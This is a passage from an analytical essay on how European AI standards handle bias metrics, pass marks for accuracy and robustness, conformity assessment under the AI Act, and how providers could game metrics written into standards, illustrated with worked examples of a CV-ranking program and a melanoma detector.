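Chance tends to produce a larger gap between the highest and lowest selection rates when more groups are compared. If a program selected people from ten groups of 50 at the same underlying rate of 40%, the lowest observed rate would typically be around 0.6 times the highest. A provider could therefore be accused of bias because of a chance difference, or could dismiss a real problem as chance.

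Yet some of the worst problems affect small groups and are easily missed. Suppose a program selects 60 of 100 majority women, 40 of 100 majority men, 40 of 100 minority women and 60 of 100 minority men. Men and women are selected at the same rate overall, as are the majority and the minority, so the impact ratio is 1 for both sex and ethnicity. But minority women are selected only two-thirds as often as minority men. Chhun and colleagues warn that a test that examines each characteristic separately can miss discrimination that arises from a combination of them.

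### What the bias standards ask for

ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report, is the oldest of the four relevant documents. It covers what bias and fairness mean, where unwanted bias comes from, how to assess it, and how to treat it over a system's life. By Smith's count, it defines 23 types of bias. The chapter on assessment starts with the confusion matrix, then covers equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false-positive rates). Predictive parity has no heading of its own. The report presents these measures as options and, as a technical report, cannot require anyone to use them. The European bodies adopted it in 2023.

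TS 12791, a technical specification that ISO/IEC (2024) prepared together with JTC 21, contains actual requirements. They follow the life of a system:

1. Identify the people whom bias could affect, including those about whom the system makes decisions.
2. Write down the requirements for reducing unwanted bias, and the conditions under which to evaluate the system. A speech recogniser, for instance, might have to cope with non-native speakers.
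3. Obtain information from suppliers on where data came from and how people labelled it. Suppliers must disclose and justify what they withhold.
4. Document and evaluate the data sources. Test data must be representative.
5. Assess the risks to groups, even if the data do not record who belongs to them.
6. Set acceptance criteria before evaluating the system, and justify them.
7. Explain the choice of input features, and consider whether any of them stand in for a demographic category.
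8. Check the metadata and labels, adjust the data where necessary and treat the risks.
9. Test the data, then test the running system.
10. Keep re-evaluating the system in use, especially when conditions outside it change.

The sixth step comes closest to a metric. The organisation sets its own tolerances for functional correctness, the standards' term for giving correct results. If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. ISO/IEC gives limits on false positives or false negatives as an example, but does not prescribe a measure or a limit.

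Whether the provider of the hiring program has anything to explain therefore depends on the measure it chooses. If the provider measures correctness by error rates, or by the share of all applicants the program classifies correctly, the two groups come out equal at 80%. If it uses precision, it has to explain a gap of 30 percentage points. Both choices seem compatible with the specification.

ISO/IEC also comments that "quantitative assessment of unwanted bias is not usually tractable" without information on the data's sources. This caution is surprising in a document on treating bias, but it is fair. A low score for group B could come from bad labels, missing data or a real difference in qualifications, and the cause cannot be identified from the score alone.

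The specification covers only classification and regression. Chhun and colleagues think the usual methods do not transfer directly to generative AI. They propose examining how a system represents groups, how it behaves towards them, and how it distributes opportunities. For a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, the distribution of opportunities is closest to the hiring example, but a provider would also have to check whether the paragraphs describe equally good candidates in different terms.

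Neither document is a harmonised standard. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that TS 12791 and a European report on data quality avoid directly answering the disputed question of what bias is and how to reduce it properly. They warn that the new European standards could be either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values.

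The draft standard on data sets, prEN 18284, will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. These metrics measure the data and provide little information about the decisions of a system trained on it. A data set that faithfully reproduces twenty years of biased hiring could score well on representativeness. It would score badly on correctness only if the recruiters' labels could be checked against a more reliable source.

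*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on documenting data bias, distinguishes the three faults named in its title. It also reports two questions that practitioners face under the Act: which biases in data lead to discriminatory models, and how much evidence of detection and correction is enough. A metric for the data set can't be used to answer either question unless someone connects it to the outcome.

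The remaining draft, prEN 18283, covers bias itself. It is meant to provide "concepts, measures and requirements", but its public summary names no metric. ETUC reported that JTC 21's experts worked on it and the data set draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, and aimed to send both to the Commission by mid-June. By November, only the bias draft of the two had appeared on NEN's list, *Draft standards open for comments*, which gives 24 November 2026 as the Dutch deadline for comments.

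Chhun and colleagues doubt that standards written for all sectors can answer questions specific to finance. The same doubt probably applies to hiring. At workshops in 2025, banks and insurers told the French supervisor that they wanted the authorities to clarify how to apply the fairness rules, and a standard that lists metrics without ranking them would disappoint these firms.

### Unwanted by whom?

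According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18283 covers "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer screening job applicants. The quoted wording does not mention rejected applicants, who have the most reason to object to a bias.

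On a strict reading, this would be a serious flaw. An employer that wanted young staff could write that preference into the specification, and the resulting bias would no longer be unwanted. The "and" could make the flaw worse, since a bias that the provider disliked and the employer liked would not be unwanted by both. ETUC's February 2026 summary uses "or" but seems narrower in another way, because it presents unintended bias as what the draft "addresses", whereas in DIN's wording the scope merely "includes" it.

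Napolitano's objection that AI companies still decide what "fair" means applies well to this phrase. The law is supposed to protect people from the companies' choices, but here those choices help define the problem.

This wording can reasonably be defended, however, because a useful program has to treat people differently, so any test for bias needs a reference point. A breast cancer detector that works only on women is not defective if its specification limits it to women. A written specification also gives an auditor something to check. The phrase ends "in the context of the AI Act", which suggests that providers cannot avoid the law simply by writing a bias into the specification. If the standard does leave out intended bias, complying with it gives no presumption of conformity on that point, and M/613 requires the annex to identify the gap.

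The defence makes the phrase tolerable, but it is still unclear. A small provider may read the scope and conclude that the standard doesn't cover a difference its client asked for. The drafters could prevent this by adding that the scope includes bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not anyone wants it. Article 10 already uses this criterion.

Davis and Schmidt see a deeper problem with leaving such questions to JTC 21. Technical experts arguably lack the legitimacy to settle them alone, and if they seek agreement among people with opposed interests, they may never reach it. The Commission responded in part by telling CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on fundamental rights. European drafters do have one advantage over ISO, since EU law has already settled some of the values.

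### Can equality law be reduced to a ratio?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that no fairness metric can replace EU equality law. Judges decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how large a difference matters and whether the employer can justify it. The Court of Justice has never set a general threshold such as 0.8.

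In the hiring example, a lawyer for group B could compare its members with everyone who applied, or with everyone in the region who could have done the job. If the advertisement demanded perfect German and many people in group B therefore never applied, the program's impact ratio would not count them. The employer would argue that the program selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups. The court would then ask whether the definition of "qualified" was necessary for the job.

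A system can discriminate even when it selects groups at similar rates. If a program deducts a point for a foreign-sounding name, that is direct discrimination against each person it affects, even if the group's overall selection rate is 0.95 times the majority's.

The objection is convincing against a metric meant to decide legality. It is much weaker against measurement in general, and Wachter and colleagues do not take it that far. They propose conditional demographic disparity as a starting point for courts. This measure shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some legitimate respect.

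In the example, group B makes up 58% of rejected applicants and 39% of shortlisted ones, a clear disparity. Among qualified applicants, it makes up 29% of both the rejected and the shortlisted, and among unqualified applicants, 62% of both. The disparity disappears once qualification is taken into account. The court can use this measure to see that the dispute is about whether "qualified" is a fair condition, but it must still decide that question.

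People who suspect discrimination also need numbers to support their claims. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but a rejected applicant rarely knows how the others fared. In *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic*, a 2007 case about Roma children in special schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. Chhun and colleagues point out that proof is especially hard when people have no access to the data or the model, or don't even know that an algorithm was involved.

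Recent work on the Act mostly agrees that it does not specify metrics for bias. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises this omission and proposes a framework for quantifying fairness. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* finds that the choice of metric is left to providers, standardisation and ultimately the interpretation of equality law. It adds that the existing obligations alone do not ensure non-discriminatory decisions.

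A bias standard cited in the Official Journal would give providers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but not with the equality directives. The provider of the hiring program could follow prEN 18283 fully and satisfy the AI supervisory authority, and its client could still lose a discrimination case over the same shortlist. A sensible standard would therefore require several measures with their uncertainty, and an explanation of any large difference, without treating any particular value as proof that the program is lawful.

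### Testing without sensitive data

To compute an impact ratio for ethnicity, a provider has to know the applicants' ethnicity, which CVs rarely state. According to Chhun and colleagues, AI models can reconstruct sensitive characteristics from income, type of contract, postcode and similar data. They therefore consider it largely obsolete to leave these characteristics out of a model and assume that this makes it fair, as was long usual in finance. If the test leaves out ethnicity too, any resulting bias is harder to detect.

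Testing for bias is legally easier for some characteristics than for others, because equality law and data protection law protect overlapping but different lists. Equality law covers age and sex, but data protection law treats them as ordinary personal data, so a provider can test for bias on these grounds under the normal data protection rules. Data protection law classes ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health as sensitive data and forbids their use unless an exception applies.

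Without such data, one imperfect option is to guess each person's group from a surname or an address, but this tends to hide differences between groups. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of each group in the hiring example, and wrong guesses are unrelated to who gets shortlisted. The apparent selection rates become 46% and 36%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.64 to 0.77, even though the program has not changed. Guessing someone's ethnicity may also create the kind of sensitive data the provider was trying to avoid.

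A paired test avoids this difficulty. The provider submits the same CV twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B, and compares the scores. The test works with invented applicants and shows whether the name affects the score. It will not reveal a penalty for living in a certain district or attending a certain school unless the tester varies those too. A third possibility is to ask a sample of applicants to state their background voluntarily, but people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

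### What changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 widened the exception that allows the use of sensitive data for bias testing. Previously, the exception was in Article 10(5) of the Act and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The regulation moved it to Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. The article allows these additional groups to use sensitive data to test for bias but does not require them to test.

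The change makes practical sense for hiring, because the company that sells the software may never see applicants' ethnicity, whereas a large employer might be able to collect it. Providers can also use the exception to prepare before the high-risk duties begin, as the legislators intended.

The conditions remain strict. An organisation must show that other data would not be adequate, restrict re-use, apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them see it. An employer that finds a low impact ratio therefore cannot simply send its records to the software company for investigation. It would presumably have to run the tests itself and share only totals. It is also unclear how an outside auditor could repeat the calculation from the original records.

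The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This protects applicants, but nobody can rerun the original test after the program's next update. To find out whether the bias has returned, the employer has to collect the data again and show again that it is strictly necessary.

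## Who sets the pass mark and who checks it

The published standards, and the drafts whose content is public, do not set a pass mark for accuracy, robustness or bias. They require the provider to choose its own, justify it and record it before the test. For most Annex III systems, the provider also decides whether the system has passed.

Article 9(8) creates the duty to have a pass mark by requiring testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Under Article 9(6), reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, the tests must help the provider find suitable risk management measures and ensure that the system performs consistently. The pass mark is therefore part of risk management, and the risk management standard matters more for it than the accuracy standard.

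Article 9(8)'s requirement that the threshold be "prior defined" is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because a provider usually knows from development roughly how well its program performs. If it expects a recall of 80%, it can set a pass mark of 75% the day before the final test and still comply with the wording. The article also does not specify who must set the threshold.

### From a harm to a number

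The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for Enquiry in 2026. According to the free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The sample contains the scope, many of the definitions and a table of contents, which shows the order of work:

1. Adopt a policy and criteria for what counts as acceptable risk.
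2. Identify hazards under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
3. Compare each risk with the criteria.
4. Test the system according to a written plan.
5. Reduce the risks and evaluate what remains, first one by one and then overall.
6. Keep collecting information after sale.

An invented calculation for the melanoma detector shows how an acceptable risk becomes a pass mark. The harm is a cancer that doctors treat too late because the detector missed it. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 users have melanoma, and half of those whom the detector misses come to serious harm, while the rest see a doctor in time anyway. If the provider accepts one case of serious harm per 10,000 users, then:

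20 × (1 − recall) × 0.5 ≤ 1

The recall must therefore be at least 90%. If the provider accepts only one case per 20,000 users, the pass mark rises to 95%. If it assumes only a fifth of the missed patients come to harm, 75% is enough. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five has melanoma, the original criterion would require 99.9%.

All four pass marks follow from their assumptions. An assessor who sees only "75%" can't tell whether the provider had good evidence about the harm or chose the assumption that suited its program.

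The detector would have to find 188 of 200 melanomas, or 94%, to show with 95% confidence that its true recall is at least 90%.

The draft does limit the provider's freedom. CEN-CENELEC expects providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, so a pass mark of 75% would be hard to defend if similar detectors reached 95%. An informative annex gives guidance on the evidence behind the criteria but sets no requirements. The only other standard the draft makes compulsory is the one on logging, transparency and human oversight, so a provider could apparently follow prEN 18228 without using JTC 21's methods for measuring accuracy, robustness or bias.

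The calculation is much harder for fundamental rights, which have their own informative annex. There is no agreed scale for the loss when the CV-ranking program overlooks a suitable applicant. A provider might accept wrongly rejecting 20 of every 100 suitable applicants, but most people would object if 15 of those 20 were over fifty. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) distinguishes compliance with fundamental rights from compliance with product safety norms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also finds that precise standards are difficult to write for discrimination and other non-physical harms.

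### Process and performance standards

Some documents fall between a process standard and a performance standard, because they specify how to measure something but not how good the result must be.

| Document | What it fixes | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Procedures and records | No pass mark for the system |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Steps from hazard to remaining risk | The provider |
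| ISO/IEC TS 12791, bias | Steps, including acceptance criteria set in advance | The organisation using it |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213, classification | How to calculate and compare metrics | The organisation using it |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft), robustness | Test methods | The provider |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy (until 2026 part of the joint draft prEN 18229-2) | Probably how to choose, declare and validate metrics | Probably the provider |
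| prEN 18283, bias | Concepts, measures and requirements | Not clear from the public summary |

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that standards that cover all sectors cannot set meaningful thresholds, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the tests and "profiles" for each sector to set the thresholds. For example, a clinical profile could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a stated rate of disease. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

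The law now offers a partial basis for this. A new paragraph in Article 40(2), reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to request standards that help providers comply jointly with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. Such a standard could contain numbers for melanoma detectors. The duty does not cover uses listed only in Annex III, such as hiring software.

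### How good is good enough?

Setting the threshold is the last of the four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analyse, and the one that most plainly involves a value judgement. An obvious approach is to compare the system with a person doing the same job. If a hospital's dermatologists find between 75% and 95% of melanomas, the provider then has to decide whether the system should match the average or the best of them. It must also decide whether the system has to do better on every metric or only on some, and whether it has to do so for every group of patients.

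The pass mark depends on what the system replaces. If the detector takes over yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform the dermatologists who did them. If it only adds a check to visits to a family doctor, a lower level may be enough. If a system does an entirely new task, there is no existing practice to compare it with, so the provider has to judge the possible harm directly.

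They conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" under the Act and expect the standards to support procedural compliance, with the enforcement authorities making the final judgement. Their argument is convincing against a single threshold for all high-risk systems, but less so against a minimum for one narrow use, such as melanoma screening in the general population, where the task, the harm and the alternatives are much the same for every product.

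### Who should answer questions of value?

A pass mark of 90% sensitivity for melanoma detection implies that missing one melanoma in ten is tolerable. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that standards bodies should not settle such questions, because the public has little part in their technical committees, which therefore lack democratic legitimacy. The committees could instead record existing consensus, but where there is none, this leaves the question to developers and users while giving a false sense of safety.

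Their alternative is "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to where a system is used would decide whether the results were acceptable. For example, the provider of the CV-ranking program would publish its recall for each age group, and an employer's works council could object to low recall for older applicants.

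This would be a clear improvement on a pass mark that nobody outside the company sees. But it relies on local people who can interpret the figures and have the power to refuse the system. Rejected applicants usually have neither the expertise nor a say in the decision. The Act also falls short of the proposal, since it entitles only the authorities to the provider's reasons for choosing its metric.

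Others would give the decision to a public body. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to handle politically contested standards as common specifications. The Weizenbaum Institute warns in a position paper that the Act relies too heavily on private governance. If the Commission set the numbers, voters would at least know whom to hold responsible, but its officials have no special knowledge of how many missed melanomas are tolerable.

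### The case for common numbers

When each provider sets its own pass mark, a strict provider can fare worse than a lax one. Suppose one company sets a pass mark of 75% for recall and its program reaches 78%, while a competitor sets 85% and reaches 83%. The first program passes and the second fails, even though the second finds a larger share of the suitable applicants. A common minimum would remove this incentive to set a low mark and let buyers compare products.

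It would also give providers more certainty. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations, from startups to large companies, about the coming standards. Many did not know what evidence they would need, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturing firm could document how it had developed its system but was unsure which methods of validating the system's performance would be acceptable.

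Uncertainty is hardest on small firms because they have fewer people to resolve it. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time, which is a heavy burden for a startup with fewer than 20 employees. A medical technology company estimated the cost of certification at more than €200,000. These estimates cover compliance as a whole, and the interviews do not show how much a common pass mark would save.

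Kilian and colleagues prefer threshold-based standards for some of the requirements, because these let a company choose how to reach the required result. They add that the committees would need more technical experts to write such standards. The lead author runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems and would probably benefit from standards with measurable results. Among the interviewees, financial technology firms feared that overly prescriptive requirements would favour established institutions over startups.

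Common numerical thresholds are therefore easiest to justify where many products do the same job and the harm is well understood. In hiring, a threshold that suits warehouse workers may be wrong for surgeons, and a badly chosen one would give legal certainty to poor products.

### Who checks before sale

Article 43 determines who carries out conformity assessments. A "notified body" is an outside organisation, often a testing company, that a member state has authorised to carry them out.

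| System | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|
| CV-ranking program and most other Annex III systems | No |
| Biometric system whose provider fully applies cited standards | Optional |
| Biometric system without such standards | Yes |
| Melanoma detector or other Annex I product | As the product law requires |

Under internal control, the procedure for most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2023 paper on the draft law, reports criticism that relying on self-assessment may lead to weak regulation, and also warns that notified bodies may lack independence from the providers they assess.

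The biometric group includes remote identification and emotion recognition. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, the notified body is compulsory where neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, or where the provider has applied the standards only in part. In October 2026 only the quality management standard had been cited, so a biometric provider could not yet avoid the outside check.

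For biometric systems, the lack of a common pass mark matters more after the Commission cites the remaining standards than before. Citation would bring the presumption of conformity and also let the provider choose internal control instead of a compulsory outside check. If the cited standards contain no numbers, the maker of a face recognition system could set its own limit on false matches, test against it and approve the result itself.

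For Annex I products, the assessment under the product law now includes the AI Act's requirements. The revised Article 43(3) also gives the notified bodies that assess these products several powers from Annex VII of the Act. They can inspect the test data, demand further tests and run their own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, they can examine the trained model. A notified body that doubts the melanoma detector's recall could test it again, but nobody has to retest the CV-ranking program before sale.

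### One figure from the test to the authority

The recall of the CV-ranking program would pass through several documents:

1. The provider writes a dated test plan with a pass mark of at least 75% recall, at 95% confidence.
2. The program finds 320 of 400 suitable applicants, or 80%. If its true recall were only 75%, it would do this well about 1% of the time, so it passes.
3. The provider puts the signed and dated test report into the technical documentation and explains why recall suits the system.
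4. The instructions for use tell employers that the recall is 80%.
5. The provider signs a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and puts it on the market.
6. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, asks for the documentation, perhaps after a complaint.

The authority is the first outsider with a right to see the full record. The dates in it can show whether the provider set the pass mark before the test, but not whether it already knew the likely result. The authority also has to find the assumptions that led to 75%, which may take some effort. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Omnibus lets small and mid-sized firms supply their documentation on a simplified form. If that form has only one line for the pass mark, it will save money but leave out the assumptions behind the mark, which are the part most worth checking.

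A more thorough authority would repeat the measurement. If one applicant in ten is suitable, it would need experienced recruiters to read about 1,000 CVs to find 100 suitable people. If the program shortlisted only 65 of them, the authority would have good evidence against the provider's claim, because a program with a true recall of 75% would shortlist so few less than 2% of the time. Few authorities will have the staff to do this often. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million, but these fines deter only providers who expect an authority to check.

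### What could rebut the presumption

If the provider has followed a cited standard throughout, the authority must show that the program does not comply. It could show that the provider did not really follow the standard, for example because it changed the pass mark after the test. It could point out that the standard does not cover the disputed requirement. Or it could present test results, such as the 65 out of 100, as evidence that the program falls short of the Act regardless of the paperwork.

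It is harder for an authority to challenge a pass mark that is simply too low. With a performance standard, the authority would only need to show that the program missed the required number. With a process standard, it has to argue that the provider misjudged what risk was acceptable, even though the provider followed the prescribed process. The best evidence would probably be that competitors do much better, or that the provider ignored a known harm.

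A performance standard has the opposite weakness, because every provider that reaches a number set too low still enjoys the presumption of conformity, and the authority has to challenge the standard. Article 79 provides for this by having authorities report when a shortcoming in a harmonised standard causes non-compliance. Under Article 82, they can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

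Bisconti and Galisai add that the strength of the presumption depends on how clearly the annex links a standard's clauses to the law. If the links are vague, the provider is more likely to face a dispute over what it was presumed to have done.

### A trial self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out an assessment of this kind on a program that recognises emotions in faces. The program was designed for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Without European standards to use, they took a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They assessed two of its six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and left out others with the same level of risk for lack of time.

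The first version identified the correct emotion out of four in 54% of cases. Further tests found that its confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% of a program that gave all four emotions the same probability. The earlier documentation had not shown this. The researchers then built a larger model, added training data and labelled the faces by sex, race and age group. The new version reached 68%, above the minimum of 60%, and they concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions.

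The assessment clearly improved the program, but the pass is less convincing. The paper does not derive the 60% minimum from any harm or accepted level of risk. The new version also fell below 60% in two tests, with 55% on blurred images and 46% for people aged 70 and over. It passed because the researchers applied the minimum only to the overall result. They considered blur easy to control in the installation and older people outside its main audience. They accepted that other uses would require fixing the age gap.

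They also called a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups acceptable, without explaining how large a gap would be unacceptable. The group labels came from software that guesses race, sex and age from a photograph, so the true gap could be larger. These choices are understandable for an art project, but a company assessing its own hiring software could reason the same way.

Autischer and colleagues stress that their exercise is not a conformity assessment under the Act. Because emotion recognition belongs to the biometric group, a commercial provider of the same program would currently need a notified body to assess it. They published the model, the test results and the documentation so that anyone can check their figures. The Act does not require a company that certifies itself to publish this much.

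## Why a metric written into a standard can become a target

A provider that assesses its own system wants the system to pass. If a standard specifies a metric, the easiest way to pass may be to raise the score without improving the system. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail under this kind of pressure. They imagine a regulator that cannot observe its real goal, G, so it accepts anything that scores at least some threshold, c, on a metric, M. For a melanoma detector, G might be how well it will serve patients, M its accuracy on a test and c the pass mark.

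### Choosing the luckiest model

"Regressional" Goodhart comes from measurement error:

M = G + noise

A model with a very high score is probably good but has probably also been lucky, so its real quality tends to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this gap unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Suppose a provider trains 100 variants of a melanoma detector and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. Every variant is truly 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. Their scores will spread around 90% with a standard deviation of:

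√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant should score about 92.4%. If the pass mark is 92%, each variant has less than a 2% chance of reaching it, but there is about a five-in-six chance that at least one of the 100 will. The provider can submit that variant and pass, although it is no better than the other 99.

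A confidence interval does not reveal the problem. For a score of 92.4% on 1,000 cases, the usual 95% interval runs from 90.8% to 94.0%, which excludes the true value. The formula assumes that nobody used the test to choose the model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that choosing a model based on test results breaks this assumption, even if developers never see the test cases. On 1,000 new cases, the winning variant would score around 90%.

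Real variants usually gain less from luck because they tend to fail on the same difficult photographs. If the correlation between their errors were 0.75, the best variant would gain about 1.2 points instead of 2.4. Real variants also differ in quality, so selecting the highest scorer helps to find a better one. If their true accuracy varied as much as the measurement error, the best variant would score about 93.4% and have a true accuracy of about 91.7%, so half of its apparent advantage would be real. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to lower a high score.

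### Extremes, shortcuts and opponents

"Extremal" Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the link between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

A robustness metric can fail in the same way. Suppose ordinary melanoma detectors change their answer for 5–15% of photographs when the photographs are blurred, and the detectors with lower rates are generally better. A developer who pushes the rate towards zero may produce a detector that responds to almost nothing in a photograph, including melanoma, much like the program that always answers "no melanoma".

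"Causal" Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a metric and its goal. For instance, a teacher can raise students' grades by hand without teaching them anything. The same can happen with bias metrics. In the hiring example, the program shortlists 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 32 of 100 from group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.64. Suppose the provider adds a step that shortlists eight randomly chosen rejected applicants from group B. Group B's selection rate rises to 40% and the impact ratio to 0.80, enough to satisfy the US four-fifths rule, even though the program's assessment of all 200 applicants has not changed.

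Only four of the 68 rejected applicants from group B are qualified, so selecting eight of them at random adds about half a qualified person on average. Precision for group B falls from 50% to about 41%. The provider could also reach 0.80 by dropping ten people from group A, which would not help anyone in group B. Either step, like a lower cut-off for one group, could itself be unlawful discrimination.

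Whether the random picks count as gaming depends on the goal. Eight more people from group B get an interview, which is a real but crude improvement if the goal is equal access to interviews. But if the program is meant to recognise ability equally well in both groups, the picks haven't improved it.

"Adversarial" Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A robustness standard that specified one blur filter could have a similar effect. Developers might train their detector to undo that filter, which would improve the test result but not performance on photographs blurred by an unsteady hand.

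A provider that knows the metric can also select among variants of its system before the regulator applies the pass mark, looking for ones that are cheap to run and whose scores overstate their quality. The pass mark then favours low cost as well as quality. Manheim and Garrabrant link this to Campbell's law, the observation that using an indicator for decisions tends to corrupt it.

The variants often occur together. A provider that picks the best of 100 models may not know about the statistical problem, or it may have trained that many to exploit it.

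### Effort moves away from what nobody measures

A metric can do harm even if nobody manipulates the score, because it changes how people spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses a worker who divides attention between tasks an employer can measure and tasks it cannot. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the test.

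In one version of the model, the worker finds an hour of work equally burdensome whatever the task. If only one task earns extra pay, the worker puts all the effort into that task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who renovates a home. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot measure care or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. This result assumes that the builder will do some work willingly without a bonus.

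The tasks may also compete only partly, or help each other. Leaving out the cost of risk, the best reward for a unit of measured effort is then:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction C₁₂ / C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the worker gives up half a unit, the reward should be 0.5. If instead work on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the reward should be above 1.

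For the melanoma detector, the measured task might be raising recall on a test set, while the unmeasured work could include visiting clinics to find out why nurses ignore alarms. An engineer who spends a week tuning the cut-off cannot spend that week in a clinic. A metric therefore does the least damage when the work that raises it is also useful in practice. For example, collecting photographs from more kinds of patients probably improves both the score and the detector's performance in practice.

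The analogy with a regulated company is imperfect because the law cannot pay a provider a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a process standard, which does not reward any particular score. But it does reward complete documentation, which takes engineers' time away from improving the detector. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on job design may be more useful. They recommend giving easily measured tasks to one person and the remaining tasks to another, so a provider could have one team work on the test metrics and another monitor how the detector performs in clinics.

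### Publishing the test

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues study what happens when people know the rule used to judge them. They model it as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" may then change its data at a cost. In their example, the number of books in a home is closely linked to a child's success at school, but if a school used that number to choose students, parents could fill the attic with unread books. They call this gaming, by which they mean gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules".

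The Jury can allow for this in advance. In the model, rejection is worth −1 and acceptance +1, so a family will spend anything less than 2 to get in. If a book costs 0.02, a family will buy up to 99 books. A school that wants families who already own at least 100 books should therefore demand 199. A family with 100 books will buy the other 99, but a family with 99 would need 100 more and will give up. The rule sorts the families correctly, but those with between 100 and 198 books have to buy books they don't need.

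A standard's drafters could make the same adjustment. If they expect providers to gain 2.4 points by picking the best of 100 models, they can raise the pass mark from 92% to 94.4%. But a provider that trained a single model with a true accuracy of 93% would then fail more than nine times in ten, so honest providers would also have to search for variants that score well by chance.

Hardt and colleagues argue that hiding the rule is unreliable because it may leak, and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions it produces. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proposes choosing the rule at random from a known set. In its experiments, a mixture of two simple rules worked better than the best single rule when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, even when contestants shared what they had learned. A robustness standard could likewise list ten disturbances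 and have an assessor pick three at random. However, the assessor would have to be independent of the provider, and most Annex III systems have no outside assessor.

### What legal force adds

All of this can happen with an ordinary research benchmark, but legal force changes the reward. A researcher gets some credit for any improvement. Under a cited standard with a pass mark of 92%, a provider at 91.9% gets no presumption of conformity on that point, while a provider at 92% gets the full presumption and has no further reason under the standard to improve. A provider just below the mark therefore has a strong incentive to gain the last fraction of a percentage point in whatever way is easiest.

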